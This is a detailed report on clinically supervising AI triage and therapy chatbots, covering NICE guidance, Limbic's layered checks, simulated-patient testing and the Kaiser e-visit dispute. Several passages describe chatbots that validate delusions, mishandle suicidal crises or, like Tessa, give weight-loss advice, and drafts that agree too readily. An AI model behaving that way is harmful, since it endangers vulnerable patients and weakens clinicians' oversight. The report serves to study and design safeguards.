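
### NICE's conditions and evidence

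NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) lets English services use Limbic Access and Wysa's tool for three years, for people aged 16 and over, while their makers gather better evidence. NICE published the guidance in July as HTE30 and later renumbered it HTG756. The makers must arrange funding for the research and confirm to NICE every year that it is on track, or NICE may revise or withdraw the guidance. After three years, NICE will decide whether services can adopt the tools routinely, and it advises services to take this into account when negotiating contracts. NICE made no recommendation on a third product, AskFirst, because its maker supplied no information.

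The evidence was limited and came mostly from the companies. The committee had ten sources on Limbic Access, including two large peer-reviewed British studies, and three on Wysa's tool. The Wysa sources were all responses to NICE's requests for information, and none compared patients who used the tool with patients who did not. Most of the researchers who published on Limbic had ties to the company. The committee said that this did not invalidate the findings but showed the need for independent research. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment* (2024), which set the scope of the work, states that even the product descriptions came from the manufacturers and public material and were not independently evaluated.

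Limbic reported that its tool saves 12.7 minutes per assessment, based on a peer-reviewed study, and Wysa reported 16 to 21 minutes, based on its own data. NICE regarded the net saving as uncertain, partly because someone still has to read the report. A clinician who spends five minutes reading it loses a good part of the 12.7 minutes Limbic reported. NICE also says that services should not use the saved time to shorten appointments and that clinicians should spend it on the patient's difficulties. The tools may therefore improve assessments but should not increase the number each clinician carries out.

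Licences cost little. Limbic charges £4.20 to £6.59 per referral, depending on volume, and Wysa charges £1.39 to £3.90, plus £10,180 to set up. NICE calculated that, even if a tool saved no time, it would be worth its licence fee if each referral produced 0.0003 of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), or about two and a half hours of full health. At NICE's threshold of £20,000 per QALY, that gain is worth £6. But the calculation counts only licence costs. NICE had little information on training, promotion or digital safety work, and its clinical experts said the safety work can be expensive.

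NICE judged the tools to be low risk, partly because users were satisfied with them and could refer themselves in other ways. It also noted that the tools inform a clinician's assessment but do not make clinical judgements. The low-risk conclusion would not apply to a service that used the same software to choose treatment.

### The Limbic Access studies

Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, analysed the records of 64,862 patients at nine services run by Everyturn Mental Health between November 2021 and August 2022. Of these, 21,568 had referred themselves through the Limbic Access tool, and 43,294 had come by telephone, web form, GP or another route. Patients who used the tool had shorter assessments and waits, were less likely to drop out or change treatment step, and were more likely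 to recover.

The researchers also compared 20,860 Limbic users who completed the clinical questions with 686 who did not, and concluded that most of the benefit came from giving clinicians useful information before the assessment. If they are right, the tool helped because clinicians read what it collected, which is a good reason to protect their reading time.

But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and people who choose a chatbot may differ from those whom a GP refers. They had no demographic data for the comparison group. They adjusted for severity, but measured it by each patient's assigned treatment step. Clinicians choose that step after the assessment, which the tool is supposed to influence, so the adjustment may have distorted the estimate of the tool's effect. In the smaller comparison, the 686 people who skipped the questions may simply have been less motivated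 to engage with treatment.

Two of the outcomes also have other possible explanations. Everyturn used the questionnaire scores to set the length of each assessment, with shorter slots for milder cases. Some of the time saved may therefore reflect this booking policy, and a patient who played down her symptoms to the chatbot would have had less time to correct that impression. Fewer changes of step, which the study counts as a sign of more accurate allocation, could equally mean that clinicians trusted their first decision for too long, since stepped care depends on moving people whose treatment is failing.

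Limbic sells the tool, and some of the researchers helped to develop it. *Conversational AI facilitates mental health assessments*, an earlier paper by Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, also linked the tool to better recovery rates, and all six authors were affiliated with Limbic.

The evidence on access is more encouraging. NICE cites a peer-reviewed study by Habicht and colleagues (2024) in which Limbic Access increased referrals from groups that mental health services often fail to reach, including ethnic minorities and people with diverse gender identities. An interview study from North West England, *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, suggests a reason. Bisexual and gender-minority participants preferred to refer themselves because it felt anonymous and spared them judgement. Of the 433 people who answered NICE's questionnaire, 82% were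 willing to use a digital tool before assessment. Some of them worried about privacy or about people who struggle with technology or reading.

Rollwage and colleagues measured six outcomes at Everyturn, but not how many people in danger the tool failed to flag. A service has to work out what such a failure would mean for its own patients.

### Thirty missed patients

In an invented example, a service receives 10,000 referrals a year, and 300 of the people referred need a clinician to contact them the same day. A screening tool with 90% sensitivity would flag 270 of them and miss 30.

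What happens to the 30 depends on when a clinician first speaks to them. We assume the clinician recognises the danger in nine out of ten of them during that conversation.

| | A clinician speaks to everyone on day 3 | The tool's routing stands until day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the tool | 30 | 30 |
| Recognised at the first conversation | 27 | 27 |
| Total days those 27 people waited | 81 | 378 |
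| Still unrecognised | 3 | 3 |

Three days is too long for someone who needed a call the same day, and two weeks is far worse. The right-hand column is also optimistic because it assumes everybody turns up. Rollwage and colleagues note that 31% of referrals to NHS Talking Therapies in 2021-22 left the waiting list before treatment began. That figure includes people who had been assessed, so it does not show how many of the 30 would leave before anyone spoke to them, but some probably would. If the tool had sent others to a self-help app, they might have no appointment at which a clinician could notice the mistake.

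The table also assumes that the clinician judges independently. A clinician who has just read a reassuring summary may ask fewer questions because of automation bias. If clinicians recognised the danger for only six in ten of the people in danger they spoke to, they would miss 12.

In 2021-22, 9% of patients in English services waited more than six weeks for their assessment, so these services cannot assume that they belong in the left-hand column. A rule that a clinician assesses everyone does little to protect patients while they wait. The service can narrow this gap in protection by having a clinician read every report by the next working day, flagged or not, and ring anyone whose answers look inconsistent or incomplete. At four minutes each, reading 10,000 reports a year would take about 13 hours a week.

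A more sensitive tool would miss fewer people but create more work. With a specificity of 95%, the tool would also flag 485 of the 9,700 people who do not need same-day contact, so staff would make 755 urgent calls a year, or about three per working day. If the service lowered the threshold so that sensitivity rose to 95% and specificity fell to 90%, the tool would miss 15 people instead of 30, and staff would make 1,255 urgent calls, or about five per working day. Making two extra calls a day seems worthwhile to find 15 more people in danger each year.

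### Kaiser Permanente's e-visit questionnaire

A dispute in Northern California concerns what happens when automated routing decisions are left unchanged. Kaiser Permanente both insures patients and provides their care, and its therapists there serve an estimated 4.6 million patients, according to Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026). The therapists' union accuses Kaiser of letting software decide what care people should get, which Kaiser denies.

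The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW, 2026) complained on 20 July to California's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans, and to the US Department of Labor. According to the union, licensed therapists used to handle first calls from new patients. They spent 10 to 15 minutes taking a brief history, asking about self-harm and deciding whether the caller needed an emergency department, an appointment within 48 hours or a routine one within ten working days. New triage therapists spent four weeks watching an experienced colleague and generally took a year to become fully competent.

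The union says that Kaiser introduced an online "e-visit" for anxiety and depression in late 2023 and changed its telephone triage in January 2024. Clerical staff without clinical licences now ask callers scripted questions, usually for less than three minutes, and an algorithm routes the callers based on their answers. The union had already complained about the calls in July 2025 (NUHW, *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators*, 2025). Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinician, told NPR that Kaiser moved her from triage to other duties in May 2025. Another clinician, Harimandir Khalsa, told NPR that her triage team in Walnut Creek had shrunk from nine people to three.

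The e-visit opens with a notice that it is for non-urgent concerns only. The notice tells people to call 911 in an emergency, or their local clinic if they are thinking of harming themselves. Up to fifteen multiple-choice questions follow, seven from the GAD-7 and eight from the PHQ-9. The form omits the ninth PHQ-9 item, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. A patient who overlooks the notice will therefore see no mention of self-harm, and no answer on the form could flag the risk.

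The union's exhibits show four completed e-visits from 2026:

| Date | PHQ score (out of 24) | GAD-7 score (out of 21) | What the screen offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps or classes; contact with a clinic if preferred |
| 1 June | 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with a partner company, Meru Health |
| 23 April | 14 | 13 | The same |
| 5 June | 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with another partner, Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |

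On 8 June the form stopped after the first four questions. On 5 June the person gave the worst possible answer to all fifteen questions and received links for booking therapy, but was not told how soon the appointment would be. A psychological wellbeing practitioner in England who saw those scores would want to speak to the patient that day. Four examples cannot establish how the system treats everyone, but the 5 June response needs an explanation.

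### What the union alleges and how Kaiser answers

The central allegation is that no clinician reviews the answers before the recommendation appears. The union points to screenshot timestamps that show the recommendation arriving within seconds. Kaiser Permanente's *E-visits gain popularity* (2026) earlier described a different process, in which a professional reviews a member's answers and the member receives a reply within four hours.

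That description may not cover mental health. Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser Permanente grows e-visits* reports that the study behind it looked at urinary infections, seasonal allergies, acne and travel advice. Another company page, Kaiser Permanente's *The fastest path to care*, says members get self-care advice immediately and any prescription from a clinician a few hours later. The timestamps are therefore strong evidence that nobody reviewed those four cases before the recommendation went out, but they cannot show whether a clinician read the answers afterwards.

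In CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), Kaiser's spokesperson said that licensed professionals still make the clinical decisions and that the tool does not use AI to make those decisions, diagnose patients or judge whether care is medically necessary. She gave no further details of the technology. Kaiser also describes the e-visit as an additional path to care and says that every screen shows a telephone number for reaching a live person. In Becker's Behavioral Health's *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system*, the company says that therapists and union representatives helped develop the tool, and that members wait an average of six days for a non-urgent appointment and no more than 48 hours for an urgent one. In KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental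 Health*, Kaiser says that it trains its telephone operators to pass emergencies to clinical staff.

It is unclear from these replies whether a clinician reads an e-visit before the patient sees the result. The waiting times do not clarify this, since a 48-hour appointment helps only patients the system has identified as urgent.

Clinicians say the system gets this wrong. Marcucci-Morris told CalMatters that she typically meets patients about two weeks after triage, and that more of them now have severe symptoms because the app or an operator wrongly decided they could wait. In *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026), Khalsa says she takes almost two dozen triage calls on a typical day, up to a third of them from patients who have struggled to find appropriate care. Both accounts are plausible, but both come from staff in a long contract dispute in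 which the union wants Kaiser to promise that AI will not replace therapists. Neither clinician gives rates of wrong decisions before and after the change, and Kaiser has not published them.

Kaiser told NPR in April that it was evaluating Limbic's tools to help members reach care but was not using them. The English results would be relevant to Kaiser's use of the tools only if a clinician assessed each patient before the software's routing took effect.

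### The California law

The union relies mainly on two sections of California's Health and Safety Code. Section 1367.03 defines triage as assessing a patient's symptoms, through communication with a doctor, nurse or other qualified professional, to determine how urgently the patient needs care. Unlicensed staff may ask questions on a clinician's behalf, but they may not use the answers to decide when the patient needs to be seen. If the telephone operators work as the union describes, that wording counts heavily against Kaiser. It is less clear how the section applies to the e-visit, because much of it concerns telephone triage and Kaiser can argue that patients may still call the number on the screen.

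The other provision, section 1367.01(k), comes from a 2024 law on algorithms in medical decisions, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 1120* (2024). A health plan's software may not replace health care providers' decisions, or deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, which only a competent licensed professional may judge. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Kaiser gains little by saying that the e-visit does not use AI for these decisions.

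Kaiser has a better argument about scope. The law governs utilisation review, in which a health plan decides whether treatment is necessary and whether to approve it. Much of the text refers to "requests by providers", and a patient filling in an online form is not a provider. The union answers that members need a referral from Kaiser to get covered therapy, so using software to offer someone an app instead is a coverage decision. One clause helps the union because it refers to requests for covered services without saying who makes them. The text supports either reading, so the regulator or a court will have to decide.

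The union also argues that the software is practising psychology and counselling without a licence, and that Kaiser should use the broader assessment criteria California prescribes for deciding the level of mental health care. The second argument is more practical. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 measure symptoms, but a patient's safety, history and ability to cope can matter more than a two-point difference in score.

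### What regulators have found

Regulators have made findings about Kaiser's mental health care but have announced none about the e-visit. In 2023 Kaiser agreed to pay a $50 million fine and invest $150 million to settle state findings of serious delays in care. In February 2025 the Department of Managed Health Care determined that Kaiser had not shown enough oversight to ensure that patients received suicide risk screening, according to the passage that the union NUHW quotes. The union says the e-visit repeats this violation, but the passage concerns Kaiser's quality-assurance programme and does not mention the e-visit.

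The department told CalMatters in July 2026 that it was investigating the new complaint and that the details were confidential. It also said no union had previously filed a complaint against a health plan over algorithms and AI in mental health care. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing that month, which Kaiser declined to attend. *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI* (Gokhale, 2026) reported that by early September the board had adopted a resolution urging the company to limit its use of AI in mental health services. The resolution puts pressure on Kaiser, whose customers include the city, but it does not establish how the e-visit works.

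### Records that would prove a review

Kaiser's own logs could probably answer the central allegation in an afternoon. Any service that says a clinician reviews each case before the recommendation goes out should be able to produce, for every patient:

- the full answers and the time the patient submitted them
- the route the software proposed, and the version of the questionnaire and rules behind it
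- the name and licence number of the clinician, and when they opened the answers
- the clinician's decision, the reason for it and the time they signed it
- the time the patient first saw the recommendation
- for anyone at possible risk, each attempt to make contact and its result

A clinician must sign the recommendation before the patient sees it. Leanne's record might show that she submitted her answers at 23:10 on Sunday, that a PWP opened them at 9:04 on Monday and signed at 9:11, and that she saw the result at 9:12. The union's screenshots capture only the beginning and end of that sequence. The software should enforce the order by withholding the recommendation until a clinician has signed, and nobody should be able to change the recorded times later. While waiting, the patient can see a message that says when a clinician will reply and whom to call in an emergency.

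California's 2024 law requires health plans to open their software to inspection, describe its oversight in written policies and review its performance periodically. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) lists the same duties for the insurers it regulates. An inspector could therefore examine the rules the software follows, but the law does not expressly require a timed record of each clinician's review.

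A log can be complete even if the clinician signs without reading. An auditor should check how long reviewers keep the answers open, how often they change the proposed route, and whether the staff rota has enough hours for the reading. A service with 2,000 e-visits a week, at five minutes each, needs about 167 hours of reading a week, or more than four full-time clinicians doing nothing else. If only one is on the rota, most of the signatures are not evidence that anyone read the answers properly.

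## Supervising automated psychoeducation and therapy exercises

Once Leanne starts guided self-help, she may believe or act on a faulty lesson from the app for months. Clinicians can prevent many such faults before she opens the app. How they do so depends on whether the lessons are scripted or generated by AI.

### Approving lessons, instructions and sources

A clinician approves a scripted lesson by reading all of it, as they would a leaflet. They also need to follow every route through it, because a page that is sensible on its own may not suit the answer that led to it. For example, if a patient is told to "try again tomorrow" every time they report that a worry-postponement exercise didn't help, they could repeat a useless exercise for weeks. The service should keep the approved version with the clinician's name and the date, and send any later edit back for approval.

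Clinicians can't read a generative tool's replies beforehand, so they have to approve its instructions, source material and test results instead. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* proposes that therapists help write the system prompt, the standing instructions that define the model's role, tone and limits. Therapists would also turn techniques such as Socratic questioning into specific instructions for the model.

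The data used to train these tools varies widely in quality. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of purpose-built tools. In twelve, developers fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further on chosen examples. One team used 56,000 question-and-answer pairs that psychologists had verified, alongside text from the web. Another, building a tool for Kenyan students, used public conversation data without adapting it and added synthetic examples. A clinician should read a sample of such data, since a model trained on poor counselling will probably imitate it.

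Tools that search a library of approved passages are easier to supervise. One in the review, Ana, finds an expert-written passage and rephrases it for the user. A clinician can approve that library page by page, although someone still has to test the rephrasing. Other tools keep the exercise fixed and use the language model only for the conversation around it.

That last arrangement is probably the best default for a service like Leanne's, and a trial of the CBT chatbot Woebot offers some support for it. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues randomised 160 adults to a generative or a rules-based version for two weeks in 2023. Both groups reported similar satisfaction and a similar sense of a bond with the chatbot. The generative version accurately reflected back what people had said 98% of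 the time, against 69% for the rules-based version. This advantage was in responding to people's own words, so it does not justify letting a model write the exercises as well.

### Writing rules that reviewers can apply

Woebot's developers, with help from trained clinicians, wrote a short set of rules for the model. The rules barred it from diagnosing, giving medical advice, using offensive language or answering off-topic questions. Before the trial, testers used the tool while playing 42 invented people, each with a history, a current mood and three negative thoughts, and saw no violations. After the trial, two members of the study team reviewed each of the 2,207 generated replies and again found none.

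They did find four replies that they disliked but broke no rule. When one user wrote only that they felt "hungover", the app replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reply passed because no rule covered making light of heavy drinking.

Rules therefore have to cover clinical mistakes as well as forbidden topics. A rule for Leanne's app might read: "Do not help the patient plan to avoid something she fears. Ask what she expects to happen, then offer the exercise her PWP has chosen." Adding an example of a good reply and a bad reply to each rule helps reviewers apply it consistently.

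A perfect result also does not rule out rare failures. If *n* independent replies contain no violation, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 2,207 replies that is 0.14%, so an app that sends 10,000 replies a week could break a rule 14 times a week without contradicting the trial. The real uncertainty is larger because the replies went to only 81 people and so were not independent. For the 42 test personas, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 7%.

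### Testing with simulated patients

Many safety tests send a chatbot one message and score the answer. These tests miss problems that develop over a conversation, so researchers now use language models to play patients. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated patient one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or help with a risky plan. They ran each combination three times with each of nine consumer chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A separate model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

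Risk scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated patient had mania or psychosis. Risk was highest when a normally supportive response, such as validation, reinforced that patient's particular problem. The researchers told the simulated patients to provoke failures and tested general-purpose chatbots, so these results do not show how often a supervised app goes wrong, but a service can use the same study design.

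Some harm may take several sessions to develop. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents counsel 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder over 369 sessions. Their software updated each patient's hopelessness and self-confidence in response to what the agent said. The researchers argue that human testers cannot do this convincingly, because someone acting a patient does not really become more hopeless after a bad session. They found that some agents validated delusions and failed to calm suicidal crises. However, the simulated hopelessness is a model's estimate, and nobody yet knows how well it predicts what would happen to a real patient.

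Simulated patients also stray from their scripts. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to simulated users who may be suicidal. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians checked conversations from this test and found that the simulated users usually showed the intended level of risk. But how openly these users disclosed that risk matched the instructions exactly less than half the time, and the clinicians noticed them repeating themselves. A test labelled "patient hides suicidal thoughts" may therefore contain a patient who states them plainly. A reviewer should read some of the test conversations before trusting the pass rate.

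Leanne's service repeats 200 test conversations before each release. It could build them from 20 patient profiles, each run ten times to catch occasional faults. One simulated patient might ask for reassurance about the same worry eight times. Another might mention halfway through that she makes herself sick after meals, and the app should then stop and refer her to the PWP. The service should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, for instance no dangerous replies and no more than four conversations with a minor breach.

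An automated grader, a language model that scores conversations against a clinical rubric, can review every conversation. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the grader's scores correlated with those of individual clinicians at 0.49, while pairs of clinicians correlated at 0.41. The grader did as well as a second clinician, but clinicians agreed so little that this is weak evidence that its scores are accurate. Before relying on a grader, reviewers should separately score the same 20 or so conversations and agree on how to interpret the rubric where their scores differ.

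### Limbic's checks before and after the language model

Testing cannot cover everything patients will write, so generative tools also need checks while they run. Limbic puts a set of smaller models and rules, the Limbic Layer, between the patient and a general language model. Suppose Leanne writes: "I'd feel so much calmer if I just stopped answering the phone at work." On the accounts of Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, and Limbic's *Our Science*, her message would go through roughly these steps:

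1. A risk model looks for suicidal thoughts or a danger of abuse to others. If it finds either, the software refers the patient to a human and the language model does not answer.
2. Other models look for attempts to manipulate the tool and for 18 sensitive topics, such as trauma that it should not probe deeply.
3. Further models estimate which of 16 thoughts, feelings and behaviours relevant to CBT are present, and keep a list of her problems and which ones the conversation has explored.
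4. A decision tree based on a CBT manual selects the next intervention, and another model gathers material for it.
5. The language model receives her message with this context and narrow instructions, and drafts a reply.
6. Output checks examine the draft for harm, for breaches of medical device rules and for failure to follow the instructions. Leanne sees the reply only after these checks.

The decision tree is the easiest part for a clinician to supervise, because they can read it like a scripted tool. The other parts need test results. Innolitics reports that the output check for harm and regulatory breaches had an F1 score of 0.73 on a dataset of 1,400 messages. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

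F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

The score alone does not show how many harmful drafts get through. A check that caught 90% of them, with 61% of its flags correct, would score 0.73. A check that caught 60%, with 93% of its flags correct, would get the same score but miss four times as many harmful drafts. A service should ask the supplier for both percentages, and ask what the patient receives when a draft fails the check.

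Leanne's message would be a hard test, because a warm reply that helped her avoid the phone might not count as harmful and would break no device rule. The most relevant models are those that rate whether a reply continues the treatment or is likely to improve symptoms, but they had the lowest scores on the list, 0.59 and 0.61. Her PWP may well be the first to notice the problem, when reading the summary before their next session.

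### The trial against therapists and bare models

In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (2026), a paper in *Nature Medicine*, Limbic researchers Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues tested whether the Limbic Layer improves therapy conversations. They recruited 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry who did not report being at risk of harming themselves, and randomly assigned each to one live, unscripted session with a licensed CBT therapist, a language model alone, or the same model with the Limbic Layer.

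Twenty-two CBT-trained clinicians then rated the anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors also use to assess human therapists. Its standard form has eleven items, each scored from 0 to 6, that cover skills such as setting an agenda, guiding discovery and agreeing homework.

Models with the layer averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for models without it. The models with the layer also outscored the therapists, and 74.3% of their sessions scored above the threshold for the top 10% of therapists' sessions. Participants rated their relationship with the AI about as highly as others rated theirs with a therapist.

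The comparison with bare models is more convincing than the one with therapists. Emora Health, an American children's therapy company, reports in *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial* that only six therapists took part, in 26 sessions. The top tenth of 26 sessions is two or three, so the headline figure of 74.3% depends on a threshold set by very few transcripts. All sessions were also in text. Therapists normally talk to patients and may do worse when typing, whereas a language model can write a full, well-organised paragraph in seconds.

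Rollwage and colleagues ran the comparison with four underlying models: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. The bare models varied in quality, but with the layer their scores were similar. This is the most useful result for a service, because suppliers regularly replace their underlying models, and it suggests that a well-designed layer can keep the quality of sessions steady when they do. But if the researchers spread the AI sessions evenly, each of the eight combinations had only about 25 sessions, far too few to reveal a dangerous reply that occurs once in 1,000.

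Transcript ratings also don't measure whether anyone got better. The participants were volunteers who had a single session, and most of the researchers worked for Limbic. The newsletter Therapist Brief points out that the study does not establish dropout rates, adverse events or lasting benefit.

Limbic examined symptoms in everyday use by analysing 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people. Most were users of a public wellbeing app in North America, and the rest were NHS patients who were also seeing a therapist. An automated grader applied the rating scale to the sessions, and clinicians scored 128 of them as a check. Limbic's press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, gives a recovery rate of 51.7% among people with the most exposure to the layer and 32.8% among those with less. However, the researchers did not randomise these users,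 and the layer is most active during structured exercises, which more motivated or less unwell people may be more likely to complete.

### Unpacked

Since 27 August 2026, Limbic has offered a full course of treatment using this technology to older and disabled Americans on Medicare. The service, Unpacked, delivers CBT through scheduled 20-minute phone calls with an AI voice agent, and patients can also call at any hour for a check-in. It runs under the FDA's TEMPO pilot, so the agency has not authorised it. It accepts people with clinically significant depression or anxiety, with clinical exclusions such as suicidal thoughts and dementia. MedTech Dive notes that patients must also speak English and have a telephone.

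Limbic set up its own medical group to employ the supervising clinicians. Its announcement, carried by City AM, says the clinicians review each patient's progress and the content of sessions, receive real-time safety alerts, and can adjust or take over treatment. If a patient is at immediate risk, the clinician follows the escalation protocol. *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*, Limbic's page for the doctors' groups that refer patients, says the service tracks PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores and reports to the patient's primary care doctor at the start, at milestones, after any escalation and at the end.

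This is review after sending, because the patient hears each sentence before a clinician can judge it. The announcement does not say whether clinicians review every session in full or how many patients each one supervises. Both details are needed to judge the supervision, because clinicians will have less time for each session as the number of patients grows. Ross Harper, Limbic's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the model lets the company "massively increase" the number of patients it can support.

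Limbic offers to find suitable patients in insurance claims data and enrol them in their own doctor's name, with the doctor's sign-off and an opt-out period for patients. Claims often show a dementia diagnosis but are much less likely to show that someone began having suicidal thoughts last month. A clinician therefore has to talk to each patient to check for exclusions before the first AI session.

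The *Nature Medicine* trial is limited evidence for this service. Its participants were volunteers who typed and had one session, while Unpacked's patients speak, have a full course and are mostly over 65. Harper says another Limbic study found that patients formed a better alliance with a voice agent than with a text one. The company told the FDA it would collect data on outcomes, safety and use, but it has not yet announced any results. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) reports that FDA advisers had recommended that developers keep exclusions to a minimum and move in steps from clinician-supervised to semi-autonomous use as the evidence allows. Unpacked starts with clinician supervision, but its long list of exclusions goes against the advice to keep them to a minimum.

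### Retesting after a change

Approval applies only to the version that clinicians tested. The FDA has a procedure for this, the predetermined change control plan, which its FDA officials also described to the advisory committee. A manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. A service can require the same of any supplier, whether or not the product is a medical device:

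| Change | What to repeat before release |
|---|---|
| One sentence in a fixed lesson | A clinician reads the whole lesson and the pages that lead to and from it |
| The system prompt | All 200 simulated conversations |
| The underlying language model | All 200 conversations, plus stored test messages for every input and output check |
| A check or its threshold | Stored messages with known answers, comparing old results with new |
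| A new function, such as answering open questions | New rules, new test conversations and full clinical approval, as for a new tool |

Repeating a conversation requires running the simulated patient again from the start. Innolitics explains that replaying an old transcript does not work because a new model may reply differently, which would change what the patient says next. Stored messages are still useful for testing individual checks, which classify one message at a time.

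Even a small edit to a prompt requires the full set. An instruction to "be warmer", added because patients found the app curt, could make it agree with Leanne about the phone. After release, the reviewer should read more conversations than usual for a week or two, and the supplier should keep the previous version available so the service can switch back the same day.

### Tessa

The best-known failure of this kind happened in 2023 and involved Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Eating disorder researchers had designed Tessa as a scripted programme on body image that could give only replies written in advance, and the company Cass ran the software.

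In May 2023, as NEDA was about to close its human-staffed helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, tried its chatbot, Tessa. She reported on Instagram that Tessa had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, and weigh and measure herself weekly. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder. The psychologist Alexis Conason got similar answers and published screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May.

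Cass's chief executive told NPR that the company had upgraded the system in 2022, adding a generative AI question-and-answer feature, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about the change, which it would not have approved. Whichever account is right, the researchers had approved only a scripted programme, and users were now talking to a version with generative AI. Neither organisation read enough of the new answers to find the problem before a member of the public did.

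Under the procedure in the table, open question answering would have counted as a new function, and clinicians would have had to write rules for it. "Do not give weight-loss advice" would surely have been among the first. Testing with one simulated patient who said she had an eating disorder and asked how to lose weight safely would probably have exposed the fault before release.

That protection depends on the supplier reporting the change. A service can check for unreported changes by asking the live tool a few standard questions every week. This works especially well for scripted software, because the same question should always get one of the approved replies. The first time Tessa gave a reply that nobody had written, NEDA could have known that the software had changed, even if the reply was harmless.

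## Choosing which between-session conversations clinicians read

Asking Leanne's app a few standard questions every week can show that the software has changed, but somebody has to read real conversations to find out what it writes to her at midnight about her job. A service with thirty patients can probably read every conversation, but one with thousands has to choose which to read, and that choice determines which mistakes it will find.

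### How the three forms of review compare

| | Review before sending | Review after sending | Review by exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's wait for a reply | Until a clinician approves it | Seconds | Seconds |
| Delay before a clinician reads | As long as the queue | Usually until the next shift | Minutes to a day if flagged; usually never if not |
| Workload | Every message | Every message | Flagged conversations and a sample |
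| Harm it can prevent | Any bad reply the clinician notices | Further harm from a bad reply the patient has already read | The same, but only in conversations that clinicians read |
| Harm found only later | Bad replies approved by mistake; danger in messages still in the queue | Anything the patient did before a clinician read the exchange | The same, plus whatever the software missed, which may emerge only through a complaint or an injury |

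Some bad replies do harm faster than others. If the app helps Leanne plan on Wednesday night how to avoid the office phone, and a clinician reads the exchange on Thursday morning, her PWP can ring her before the avoidance becomes a habit. If the app told her it was safe to double her sleeping tablets, a review on Thursday morning might come too late. Reviewing replies after they are sent therefore works best for a tool whose worst likely mistake is poor therapy, which is one more reason to keep medication advice off the list of permitted tasks.

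Review before sending can stop both mistakes, but it controls only what the patient receives. If a patient writes that she wants to die, her message waits in the same queue as other patients' homework unless an alert moves it to the front.

A service can also have clinicians review replies sooner after they are sent. Alan, a health company, requires a doctor to rate every reply from its medical chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). A mental health service could copy that rule, but it would need a clinician on shift whenever patients can send messages.

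### Approving drafts in written therapy

Review before sending is most practical where patients already expect to wait. In internet-based CBT, patients work through online modules and a therapist comments on their exercises about once a week. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 263 Swedish adults to a nine-week programme of this kind or a waiting list. In two of the six groups, a language model drafted the feedback and a licensed psychologist checked every draft before it was sent.

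The psychologist changed none of the drafts. They may all have been good enough, or the psychologist may have stopped looking hard for faults. Because either is possible, a service should not treat an unbroken run of approvals as proof that the checking works.

Social anxiety fell substantially with both AI and human feedback. Scores ended 1.15 points higher after AI feedback than after human feedback on a 68-point scale, a small difference, but the margin of error was too wide to establish that AI feedback was no worse. The trial stopped early, well short of its planned 480 participants. Neither kind of feedback clearly outperformed the same programme without feedback.

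AI drafts might save clinicians time writing replies. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) asked four Danish psychologists to answer fictitious patient messages, and each reply took a median of 18 minutes. Fifty-four clinicians then rated five of these replies and five AI replies without knowing which was which, and scored them almost equally for overall quality. Some raters found the AI replies generic and too reluctant to challenge the patient. Clinicians approving drafts should look for this reluctance in particular, because an agreeable draft is easy to approve. The experiment did not measure how long checking and editing drafts would take, so the net time saving is unknown.

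### Reading everything in the Therabot trial

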